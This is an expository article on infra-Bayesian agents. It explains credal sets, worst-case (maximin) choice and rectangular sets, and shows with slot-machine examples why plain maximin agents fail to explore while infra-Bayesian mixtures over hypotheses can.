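# How infra-Bayesian agents explore: priors over sets of environments and the problem of excessive caution

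## Background: environments, credal sets and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act in a world too complicated for it to describe completely. AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses partial descriptions, which specify some features of the world and leave the others open. It plans for the worst case that each description allows.

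Planning for the worst gives an agent firm guarantees, but it may also keep the agent from learning. To find out whether an unfamiliar option is any good, the agent has to give up something safe for a while, and an agent that expects the worst of everything unfamiliar would seem never to have a reason to do so. Whether an agent that plans for the worst has reason to explore depends on what exactly it assumes the worst about, and stating that requires a few definitions.

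### Agents, environments and regret

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of machine learning agents that learn by acting. At each time step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen. A *policy* specifies what the agent does after every possible history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible course of events, and therefore the policy's expected utility in that environment.

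*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates exploration and exploitation with a bird facing three levers. Each lever drops seeds with a fixed probability that the bird doesn't know. If the bird tries Lever 3 and seeds come out, stepping on it again *exploits* what the bird knows. Stepping on Lever 1 instead *explores*. The bird may miss a meal now, but it may also find a lever that is better for the rest of its life. A famished bird that cares only about the next few seeds can end up using a mediocre lever forever.

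How much exploration makes sense therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The *horizon* is the number of steps that count. Infra-Bayesian work usually takes it to be infinite and uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, to shrink the weight of later steps. If the agent receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 at step $t$, its utility is

$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

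where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the first ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight, so ten steps spent testing levers could cost the agent most of what it will ever get. With $\gamma=0.999$ the same ten steps carry about 1 percent. A growing horizon, in this setting, means that $\gamma$ approaches 1.

*Regret* measures how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the true environment. For a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$,

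$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

A patient bird can usually make its regret small, because the reward it loses while testing the levers is small compared with what it gets over a long life of using the best one. Patience is not enough when there is a *trap*, an action whose bad consequences can never be undone. Gelb borrows an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In one environment, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In a second environment, the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second, so its regret is at least one half in one of them, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. No exploration strategy avoids this, whether the agent is Bayesian or infra-Bayesian.

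### Why the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses

A Bayesian agent has a prior, which assigns probabilities to environments before any evidence arrives. If the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero, it has a "grain of truth" and the problem is *realizable*. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) notes that this convergence covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. For example, a bird that never touches Lever 2 may never correct a false belief about that lever.

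*Non-realizability* means that none of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Sometimes this does little harm. Gelb considers an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, this probability approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. The agent does worse if the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. No matter how many runs it has seen, at the end of each one it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up at all in the next run, which is longer than all the previous runs together.

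A real-world agent's hypotheses will almost certainly not include the true environment. The agent has to do calculations with its hypotheses, usually with many of them, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, so it cannot take less. One reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes tell apart two hypotheses that it could never evaluate. For example, one function might return the size of a network's largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and another the size of its largest group with no joins at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general. Yet a learner that may ask about any network can ask about one in which every pair of $n$ points is joined, and the value, $n$ or 1, shows which function it faces. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that people could write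 down, without already knowing the universe, a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although it is a judgement about plausible classes and not a theorem.

The difficulty is greater when the environment includes other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class, and if one player adopts it, the other player's hypotheses don't include it. Finding a general and natural class that contains a learning strategy able to do well against all its members is still an open problem.

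Without realizability, Bayesian agents have stronger guarantees for their predictions than for their actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, has bounded prediction errors even without realizability, but that the existing proofs that its actions are good all require it. The standard fallback in learning theory is an "agnostic" guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, achieving this in reinforcement learning usually requires an unmanageable amount of data.

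### Credal sets and imprecise hypotheses

Kosoy avoids this problem by letting hypotheses be incomplete. An example from a 2021 interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP is an endless sequence of bits in which every bit at an even position is 0, while the bits at odd positions may follow no computable rule. A Bayesian agent must assign probabilities to the odd bits, and any distribution it can handle is computationally simple, so it ends up certain that the odd bits are simple too. Averaging over many such distributions does not help, because the average is another distribution of the same kind. The agent can instead represent only the useful fact that the even bits are 0, by taking the set of *all* distributions under which this is certain and not choosing among them. That set contains the true distribution, even if the agent could never have written it down.

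A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution can be justified. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. For example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which at most 25 are red, and nobody has any information about the exact count. The probability that the next draw is red could be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.25. Convexity adds every mixture of these, which gives the whole interval from 0 to 0.25, and closure means that the endpoints are included. The set includes mixtures because someone who can rule out neither of two distributions, and has no view about which is likelier, has no grounds for ruling out a coin toss between them.

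An *imprecise hypothesis* applies this idea to environments. It is the claim that the true environment lies in a certain convex set. (The literature also uses the names "law", "causal law" and "belief function".) For the bird, such a hypothesis might be that Lever 1 drops seeds at least 60 percent of the time, with no assumptions about the other two levers. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is the special case where the set has a single member. The true environment still has to lie inside one of the agent's sets, but a set defined by one simple regularity is far easier to get right than a full description of the world.

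### The maximin rule and Murphy

With a set of environments in place of one, a policy no longer has a single expected utility. The *maximin rule* is to choose the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. For a hypothesis $h$,

$$V_h(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in h}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],\qquad \pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V_h(\pi).$$

Authors who use losses instead of utilities call the same rule minimax. If the hypothesis is true, the policy earns at least $V_h(\pi)$ in expectation. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), who built the first working agent of this kind, write in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that this lower bound makes the rule attractive for safety.

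*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives the name *Murphy* to an adversary that looks at the agent's policy and then chooses, from the environments the hypothesis allows, the one in which that policy does worst. The name stands for the minimum in the formula, so no such adversary need exist. In an environment less harmful to its policy than the worst case, the agent will do better than the guarantee.

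The maximin rule takes the minimum over *expected* utilities, so the agent assumes the worst about the urn's composition but still averages over the chance of the draw. Consider a ticket that pays one dollar if the ball drawn is not red. In the worst case the urn has 25 red balls and the ticket is worth 75 cents on average, so the agent will buy it for 60 cents. An agent that considered only the worst single outcome, a red ball, would pay nothing for the ticket. A ticket that pays on red has a worst-case value of zero under the maximin rule, because the urn may contain no red balls.

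Caution can prevent losses. In a thought experiment that Gelb retells, there are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A questioner called Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the people answering, decides which question to ask. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks his chance of being right is one half whichever question comes up, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can pick one that he gets wrong. His true expectation is $\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475$, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might be choosing. Her worst-case expectation is negative if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses. If Omega were in fact choosing by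 coin toss, she would be giving up 5 cents a round on average.

### From economics to learning agents

Worst-case choice over a set of distributions is older than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in a journal in 1989, began from a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a correct bet on a colour pays 100 dollars. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability distribution fits this preference, since red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below one half. The preference can be explained by a set of distributions if people value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences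 satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising the smallest expected utility over a closed convex set of priors. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally attractive bets to be at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, for example, is a valuable hedge because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

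The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* credits Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* with much of the popularity of the term "imprecise probability". According to the account on AXRP, Kosoy knew that literature only vaguely at first, and regards the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel published the theory in August 2020 as a series of long technical posts. They have since added a note that the notation is obsolete, and they refer newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

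In reinforcement learning, unlike in a single bet on an urn, an action can change what the agent knows when it next has to choose. The designer must also decide how to represent the agent's uncertainty. A *plain maximin agent* puts every environment it considers possible into one set and applies the maximin rule to that set. Kosoy and Appel's agent has a prior over several imprecise hypotheses, and it takes the worst case within each and averages across them using the prior. The two agents may consider exactly the same environments possible and still disagree about whether to spend a step trying an untested lever.

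## Why a plain maximin agent may never explore

A choice between two slot machines shows the problem. Each round, the agent plays one machine and sees what it pays. The safe machine always pays 0.5. The risky machine pays 1 or 0, and the agent knows nothing about the probability of a payout, which may be anything from 0 to 1 and may change arbitrarily between rounds. On the scale used earlier, earning 0.5 every round gives a utility of 0.5.

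### Playing safe for ever

The plain maximin agent's set includes an environment in which the risky machine never pays. Take any policy, and let $w$ be the expected share of the total discounted weight that it spends on the risky machine in that environment. There it earns $0.5(1-w)$, so its worst-case value satisfies

$$V(\pi)\le 0.5\,(1-w).$$

Always playing safe earns 0.5 whatever the risky machine is like, so any policy with $w>0$ has a lower guarantee. Waiting for evidence that the risky machine pays well doesn't help, because that evidence comes only from playing it. A policy that would ever try the risky machine will also try it in the environment where it never pays, so the maximin rule chooses the safe machine in every round.

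A longer horizon does not make the agent explore. With $\gamma=0.999$, one test in the first round lowers the guarantee by only 0.0005, but in the worst case no later gain makes up for this loss. If the risky machine actually pays with probability 0.7 in every round, the agent never learns this. It forgoes an average of 0.2 per round, and its regret is 0.2 however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

A plain maximin agent may never explore even if the risky machine has some chance of paying in every environment and its odds never change. Suppose the agent knows that this chance is fixed at either 0.3 or 0.7. If it is 0.3, each test earns 0.2 less on average than the safe machine, and the agent can learn only that it should have stayed with the safe machine. Always playing safe therefore still has the highest guarantee.

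### When the maximin rule favours testing

Now replace both machines with a new pair, A and B. One pays 1 with chance 0.8 and the other with chance 0.2, and which is which stays the same for ever. The agent's set consists of the two possible environments and their mixtures. (A mixture amounts to a coin toss at the start that settles which machine is the good one. Its expected utility lies between those of the two environments, so it is never worse than both.)

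An agent that always plays A has a guarantee of 0.2, because B may be the good machine. Tossing a fair coin every round guarantees 0.5. But the agent can do better by learning. Suppose it picks a machine at random, plays it once, stays with it for ever if it pays and otherwise switches for ever. Whichever machine is the good one, the agent ends up on it with probability 0.8, so after the first round it earns

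$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

a round on average. If it instead plays the first machine three times and goes by the majority of the results, it ends up on the good machine with probability 0.896 and then earns about 0.74 a round. With a longer horizon it can afford more tests, and its guarantee approaches 0.8.

The agent loses nothing by running these tests instead of tossing a coin, and it would run them even if they lowered its reward at first. Suppose we add a safe machine that pays 0.6. Each of the three tests then earns 0.1 less on average than the safe machine, but afterwards the agent earns about 0.14 more per round than the safe machine pays. With $\gamma=0.999$, the three test rounds carry 0.3 percent of the total weight, so testing has a much higher guarantee than always playing the safe machine.

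A maximin agent can explore, but it won't if the set contains an environment where trying something loses reward and teaches the agent nothing it can use. The cautious policy must also earn no more than its guarantee in that environment, since otherwise a small loss there would not lower the minimum. Always playing safe earns exactly 0.5 in every environment, so one environment where the risky machine is worse is enough to rule out testing it. With A and B, the test result improves the agent's later choices in both environments.

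A large set of environments will usually contain a discouraging one. An agent that knows little about the world has to allow for many ways an unfamiliar action might turn out badly, and one of them is enough to stop a plain maximin agent from trying the action.

### A coin biased once and a coin biased at every flip

The example with A and B depends on the good machine staying the same. Appel illustrates why this matters with a coin whose flips the agent must predict. If Murphy chooses the coin's bias once, at the start, past flips are evidence about future ones. The agent can use them to estimate the chance of heads, guess the more likely side, and do well in the long run whatever bias Murphy picked. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, for example, the agent will soon be right about 70 percent of the time. If Murphy can choose a new bias for every flip, past flips are useless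 as evidence and no strategy helps.

The maximin rule may not favor learning even when learning is possible. The coin with a fixed bias might be fair, in which case every way of guessing is right half the time. Estimating the bias and guessing at random therefore guarantee the same success rate, one half, so a plain maximin agent has no reason to prefer estimating.

Economists have studied the same difference with urns. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) describes an urn of five black and white balls. A coin toss settles the colour of one ball. Of the other four, the agent knows only that at least one is black and at least one is white. Every period, the agent sees one ball drawn and put back. If the urn stays the same, the agent can hope to learn its composition, and in the long run it should bet as if the observed share of black balls were the true one. In another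 version, a new administrator replaces the four balls every period without knowing what earlier administrators did. There, the agent can learn at most the colour of the coin-toss ball. Even when it is sure that this ball is black, the chance that the next draw is black may still be anything from two fifths to four fifths, and further draws will not narrow the range.

The two urns look identical before the first draw. Epstein and Schneider argue that someone who has seen one black ball from each should prefer to bet on black from the urn that stays the same, because a draw from that urn is better evidence about the next one.

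Sets that allow a fresh choice at each step are called *rectangular*. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) defines a set as rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be spliced together from its members. A splice takes the probabilities for the next step from one member and, for each possible outcome of that step, the probabilities for everything afterwards from any member. The risky machine's set is rectangular because the machine's chance of paying can be anything in any round, regardless of what came before. The set for machines A and B is not rectangular, because it contains no environment in which A is the good machine today and B is the good one tomorrow.

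Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular, but for machines A and B the enlargement removes the reason to test. The smallest rectangular set that contains the two original environments also contains every pattern of swaps between them. Machine A's past payouts are then no guide to its future ones, and the best guarantee falls from nearly 0.8 to 0.5, which the agent can get by tossing a coin each round.

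One reason to accept rectangular sets anyway is *dynamic consistency*, which means that an agent has no cause to abandon its earlier plans as information comes in. Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent that obeys the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms at every stage is dynamically consistent only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. They take the enlarged set to represent the agent's preferences, so it need not match the list of environments the agent believes possible. They concede that in a version of Ellsberg's urn, enlarging the set reverses a choice that most people find natural. An agent with a rectangular set can still learn if the range of next-step probabilities narrows as evidence accumulates. With A and B the range never narrows, because every finite run of payouts is possible in both of the original environments.

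### Robust control and policies that do not learn

Engineers face the same choice when they design a controller for a system they know only roughly, such as an aircraft whose exact mass may vary. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) distinguishes a *static* model, in which nature picks the system's behaviour once and for good, from a *dynamic* model, in which nature may pick again at every step. The paper notes that users usually care about the static model, but most algorithms solve the dynamic one because it is easier.

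The substitution is harmless for some purposes. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that, for rectangular sets, the two models give the same answer if the agent uses only *stationary* policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. But a policy that explores has to remember what it found. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example much like machines A and B, in which one action leads to a good state with chance $p$ and the other with chance $1-p$. If $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and never changes, a stationary policy can guarantee only an even chance of reaching the good state on each attempt, while a policy that keeps a record can work out which action is better. The equivalence does not extend to policies that keep a record, and Zouitine and colleagues point out that finding the best of these in the static model is NP-hard, which makes an efficient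 general method unlikely.

The usual form of rectangularity in this field is even stricter, because it lets nature choose separately for each action as well as for each state. Applied to A and B, it would allow an environment in which both machines pay with chance 0.2, and no policy could guarantee more than that. Zouitine and colleagues describe the resulting policies as very conservative by design, especially when the set is large.

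### Ambiguity-averse agents in bandit problems

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among slot machines, or "arms", whose payouts the player has to discover by playing. In economics, *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) studies players who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds. These players apply the maximin rule to a rectangular set of priors and update each prior separately. They have less reason to try an arm when its own payouts are more ambiguous, and more reason when the other arms are more ambiguous. Li suggests that this may be why people are slow to experiment with new technologies and consumer products.

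Ordinary risk, by contrast, typically encourages exploration, according to Li's dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*. Suppose an untried arm is equally likely to pay 0.8 every round or nothing at all, and a safe arm pays 0.5. The untried arm's expected payoff is 0.4, but a patient Bayesian will still try it once, keep it if it pays and otherwise return to the safe arm, for an expected long-run average of 0.65. If the untried arm were certain to pay 0.4, the Bayesian would have no reason to try it. The spread makes the arm worth trying because the player can keep the good outcome and avoid the bad one by switching back. A maximin player with no probabilities for the two cases gets no benefit from the spread, since the worst case is always that the arm pays nothing.

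This kind of caution can sustain itself. Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty*, observe that a player who keeps using one strategy in a stable environment eventually learns its odds, while the odds of untested strategies remain as unclear as before. The more averse to ambiguity the player is, the more equilibria of this kind there are. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, call the bad ones "certainty traps". Unlike a trap with irreversible consequences, a certainty trap leaves the player free to switch strategies at any time, but the player never has a reason to do so.

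The evidence from people is mixed. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* describes experiments in which subjects undervalued playing ambiguous arms but would pay too much to be told how good those arms were. Ambiguity aversion predicts both errors, but it also predicts that they vary with small changes in the mean and variance of the payouts, and they did not.

Ambiguity aversion can also lengthen the search for information. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, by Auster, Che and Mierendorff, considers someone who decides how long to gather evidence before taking an irreversible action. A worst-case decision maker tends to gather more evidence than a Bayesian would when uncertainty is modest, and may stop earlier when it is high. This problem differs from the one with the safe and risky machines because the evidence bears on a decision the person has to make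 anyway.

How strongly ambiguity can suppress exploration is clearest in a model that gives an exact formula. In Pourbabaee (2021), *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, a safe arm pays at a known rate $r$ and another arm pays at either a low rate $\underline\theta$ or a high rate $\bar\theta$. The player has an ordinary probability $p$ that the rate is high. Random noise hides the true rate, and it is the distribution of this noise that is ambiguous: an imagined opponent may shift it at every moment to hurt the player, but pays a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, so a small $\alpha$ means a very ambiguity-averse player. The player uses the uncertain arm only when $p$ is above the cut-off

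$$\bar p=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,\eta}{\lambda-\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{r-\underline\theta}{\bar\theta-\underline\theta}+\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2\alpha(\bar\theta-\underline\theta)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the rate at which the player discounts the future, and $\lambda>1$ depends on the noise, the discount rate and the gap between the two possible rates. The second term of $\eta$ is the effect of ambiguity. It acts like a fixed fee for using the arm, and the fee doesn't shrink as the player learns.

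Pourbabaee illustrates this with $r=0.2$, $\underline\theta=0$, $\bar\theta=1$, $\delta=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.4$. A player with no aversion to ambiguity will try the uncertain arm if the chance that it is good is above about 4.5 percent. The arm would match the safe one on immediate payoff only at 20 percent, and the difference reflects the value of what the player may learn. As aversion grows, the cut-off rises to about 32 percent at $\alpha=0.14$ and 100 percent at $\alpha=0.09$, where the player never tries the arm unless certain that it is good. Between these extremes the player does explore, even though the opponent can interfere at every moment, because the player averages over the two possible rates and is pessimistic only about the noise.

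## Averaging across hypotheses makes testing worthwhile

Like Pourbabaee's player, an infra-Bayesian agent is pessimistic about only part of what it doesn't know. It assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across them.

The agent chooses between the safe machine, which always pays 0.5, and the risky machine, which pays 1 or 0. It considers two hypotheses about the risky machine. Under hypothesis I (for "ignorance"), the chance of a payout can be anything in any round. Under hypothesis G (for "good"), the chance can also vary from round to round but is never below 0.7.

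Hypothesis I contains every environment in G, so adding G makes no difference to a plain maximin agent. Its set still includes the environment in which the risky machine never pays, so it plays safe forever. An agent with a prior gives G its own weight.

### The value of a policy

Let the hypotheses be $h_1,h_2,\dots$ and let their prior weights be $w_1,w_2,\dots$, which add up to 1. The agent values a policy $\pi$ at

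$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in h_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

and chooses the policy with the highest value. A prior used in this way is an *infra-Bayesian mixture*. If every hypothesis contains a single environment, the minimum has nothing to choose from and the formula gives ordinary Bayesian expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, the formula gives the maximin rule.

Suppose the agent will play only one round. The safe machine is worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. The risky machine is worth at least 0.7 under G and possibly nothing under I, so if G has weight $w$, playing it is worth $0.7w$. With $w=0.5$ that is 0.35, so the agent chooses the safe machine. It would choose the risky machine only if $w$ were above 5/7, or about 0.71.

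A plain maximin agent doesn't weight its hypotheses and values a policy at its lowest worst-case value across them. The software of Aryal and colleagues offers both a weighted "classical mixture", which follows the formula above, and an unweighted "Knightian mixture", which merges the sets and takes the worst case over all of them. Suppose one policy has worst-case values of 0.9 and 0.4 under two hypotheses, and another has 0.5 under both. The second policy scores higher under the Knightian mixture, 0.5 to 0.4, but the first scores higher under the classical mixture with equal weights, 0.65 to 0.5.

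### A maximin agent with a smaller set

On AXRP, Kosoy described the same agent in a second way. Each choice of one environment from every hypothesis gives an average environment, weighted by the prior. These averages form a new convex set, and the agent applies the maximin rule to that set.

As with the mixtures of machines A and B, averaging environments amounts to a lottery held once, before the first round. It selects environment $\mu_i$ with probability $w_i$. A policy's expected utility in the result, $\mu=\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, is the weighted average of its expected utilities in the environments that the lottery might select:

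$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i,\pi}[U].$$

To find the worst environment in the combined set, Murphy has to choose $\mu_1$ from $h_1$, $\mu_2$ from $h_2$ and so on, so as to make this sum as small as possible. Each term depends on only one of these choices, so Murphy can minimise the terms one at a time:

$$\min_{\mu_1\in h_1,\;\mu_2\in h_2,\dots}\;\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i,\pi}[U]=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu_i\in h_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i,\pi}[U].$$

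The right-hand side is $V(\pi)$, so the two descriptions agree about every policy.

An agent with an infra-Bayesian mixture is therefore still a maximin agent, but its set is smaller than the plain maximin agent's. The plain agent's set contains lotteries over the hypotheses with any weights, including the lottery that gives the worst hypothesis a weight of 1. The mixture agent's set contains only lotteries that give each hypothesis its prior weight, so Murphy can choose freely within a hypothesis but can't make it more likely. Every policy has at least as high a value for the mixture agent as for the plain one, and many have a higher value.

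With equal weights on G and I, the set no longer contains the environment in which the risky machine never pays. The closest environment Murphy can choose is one where a fair coin toss decides whether the machine never pays or pays with chance 0.7. In that environment, a single payout would prove that the machine pays with chance 0.7.

The combined set is not rectangular, although I and G each are. Murphy cannot repeat the toss after every round. If the toss selects G, the machine stays good for ever, so past payouts can be evidence about future ones.

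The second description also shows that the agent's choices don't depend on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. Two priors with different hypotheses and weights may produce the same combined set, and then the agent ranks all policies identically under both.

### One precise hypothesis plus total ignorance

Economists and statisticians use a simple mixture of this kind, called $\varepsilon$-contamination. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe someone who is nearly certain that a particular probability distribution $\mu$ is correct. With chance $\varepsilon$, though, this conviction is completely wrong, and then the person knows nothing about the true distribution. Such a person values a bet at

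$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]+\varepsilon\,\min u ,$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome and $\min u$ is the utility of the worst outcome the bet could have. This is an infra-Bayesian mixture of two hypotheses. One contains only $\mu$, and the other contains every distribution. Nishimura and Ozaki also give the version with a single set, which consists of all distributions $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon q$, with $q$ unrestricted.

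A bet that pays 1 with probability 0.6 according to $\mu$, and nothing otherwise, has value $0.6(1-\varepsilon)$, so the person prefers it to a certain 0.5 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth. Someone who applied the maximin rule to the set of all distributions would value the bet at zero.

Nishimura and Ozaki proved that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy seven axioms. Five come from earlier work by David Schmeidler. Under the sixth, the person never prefers a bet to a lottery that gives the bet's best outcome with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and its worst with probability $\varepsilon$. The seventh requires the rest of a bet's value, after setting aside the share $\varepsilon$ that goes to the worst outcome, to behave like ordinary expected utility. With $\varepsilon=0$, the axioms reduce to a standard set for expected utility. The weight on total ignorance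 therefore affects which bets a person accepts or refuses.

### Hypotheses that drop out of the choice

Total ignorance sometimes has no effect on which policy the agent chooses. If every policy has the same worst-case value $c$ under some hypothesis with weight $w$, that hypothesis adds $wc$ to the value of every policy, so the ranking of the policies depends only on the other hypotheses.

Appel used this fact to answer a reader who imagined an agent playing slot machines while a meteor could come through the ceiling and kill it at any moment. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and gamble, but doubted that worst-case reasoning would let it. Appel's agent gives 95 percent to the hypothesis that the machines behave normally and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor whatever the agent does, so every policy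 scores the same and the agent chooses as if the machines were certain to behave normally. The possibility of a meteor that brought everlasting bliss wouldn't affect the agent's choice either, for the same reason.

A plain maximin agent with the meteor in its set of environments has a worse problem, because every policy ends in death in the worst case, so it has no reason to prefer good gambling to bad.

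The reader replied that a meteor need not make all actions equally good. A doomed agent might still benefit from a tearful goodbye, and an agent that assumed the worst would spend its time on goodbyes. Appel agreed that this would happen if the agent had no probability for the meteor. With a prior over the two hypotheses, the agent multiplies the benefit by the meteor hypothesis's weight. Suppose a long round of goodbyes adds 0.02 to the agent's utility if the meteor comes and subtracts 0.1 in lost winnings if it doesn't. The weighted benefit is $0.05\times0.02=0.001$ and the weighted loss is $0.95\times0.1=0.095$, so the agent keeps gambling. If a quick phone call to its parents brought the same benefit and subtracted only 0.001, the weighted loss would be 0.00095, and the agent would make the call.

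Hypothesis I affects the agent's choice in the slot machine example because it guarantees 0.5 a round to an agent that plays safe and nothing to one that always takes the risk. If the agent were less certain about the safe machine, hypothesis I might no longer affect the choice. Suppose hypothesis I allows *both* machines to pay anything in any round, while G still has the safe machine paying 0.5. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero under I, so the agent acts on G alone and plays the risky machine from the first round, even if G has a weight of only 0.01 and there is only one round to play.

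Knowing less makes the agent bolder, odd as that may seem, because a mixture agent is restrained by hypotheses under which caution earns more than exploring. A hypothesis under which exploration may be punished can have this effect, but one under which no policy is guaranteed any reward can't.

### Assuming the worst only about the unknowable

Another reader raised the general objection with Kosoy that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average one. For example, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a plan based on how well it would turn out if that happened.

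Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, so it does not plan for the worst case overall. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. According to Kosoy, the agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown. Kosoy compared this to logic, in that the agent collects every gain it could prove from the regularities it has learned and counts on no others.

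This answers the objection about strokes, provided "unknowable" means unknowable *to this agent*. If none of the agent's hypotheses describes a regularity, the agent keeps assuming the worst about it, even if another observer would find it obvious. The agent must also have enough time to learn. With one round left, it treats the risky machine much as it would if nobody could ever learn how the machine behaves.

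### Solving the slot machine example

With more rounds to play, the agent can test the risky machine while limiting its losses. Appel proposed a similar plan for a different problem, in which an agent bets on bits that another agent chooses. The bits may be slightly predictable, or they may come from an opponent who wants the bettor to lose. Appel suggested betting occasionally and giving up after losing too often. The bettor then wins if the bits are predictable and loses little otherwise.

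For the slot machines, consider this policy: play the risky machine until failures exceed successes by 4, then play safe for ever.

Under hypothesis I, suppose the agent has seen $s$ successes and $f$ failures so far. It has earned $s$, while the safe machine would have paid $(s+f)/2$, so it is behind by

$$\frac{s+f}{2}-s=\frac{f-s}{2}.$$

The agent stops playing when $f-s$ reaches 4, so it never falls more than 2 behind, however many rounds there are. Murphy can cause this loss by never letting the machine pay, but can't make it any larger. To keep the agent playing for a long time, Murphy has to let the machine pay nearly half the time, and then the agent loses almost nothing by playing.

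Under hypothesis G, the danger is that bad luck makes the agent give up on a good machine. Suppose the chance of a payout is exactly 0.7 in every round, and let $q$ be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. The first play is a failure with probability 0.3, and that is enough. Otherwise successes are one ahead, and failures have to gain one twice. So

$$q=0.3+0.7q^2 ,$$

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. Since successes tend to pull ahead, the correct solution is 3/7. To get four ahead, failures have to gain one four times, which happens with probability

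$$\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^4\approx0.034 .$$

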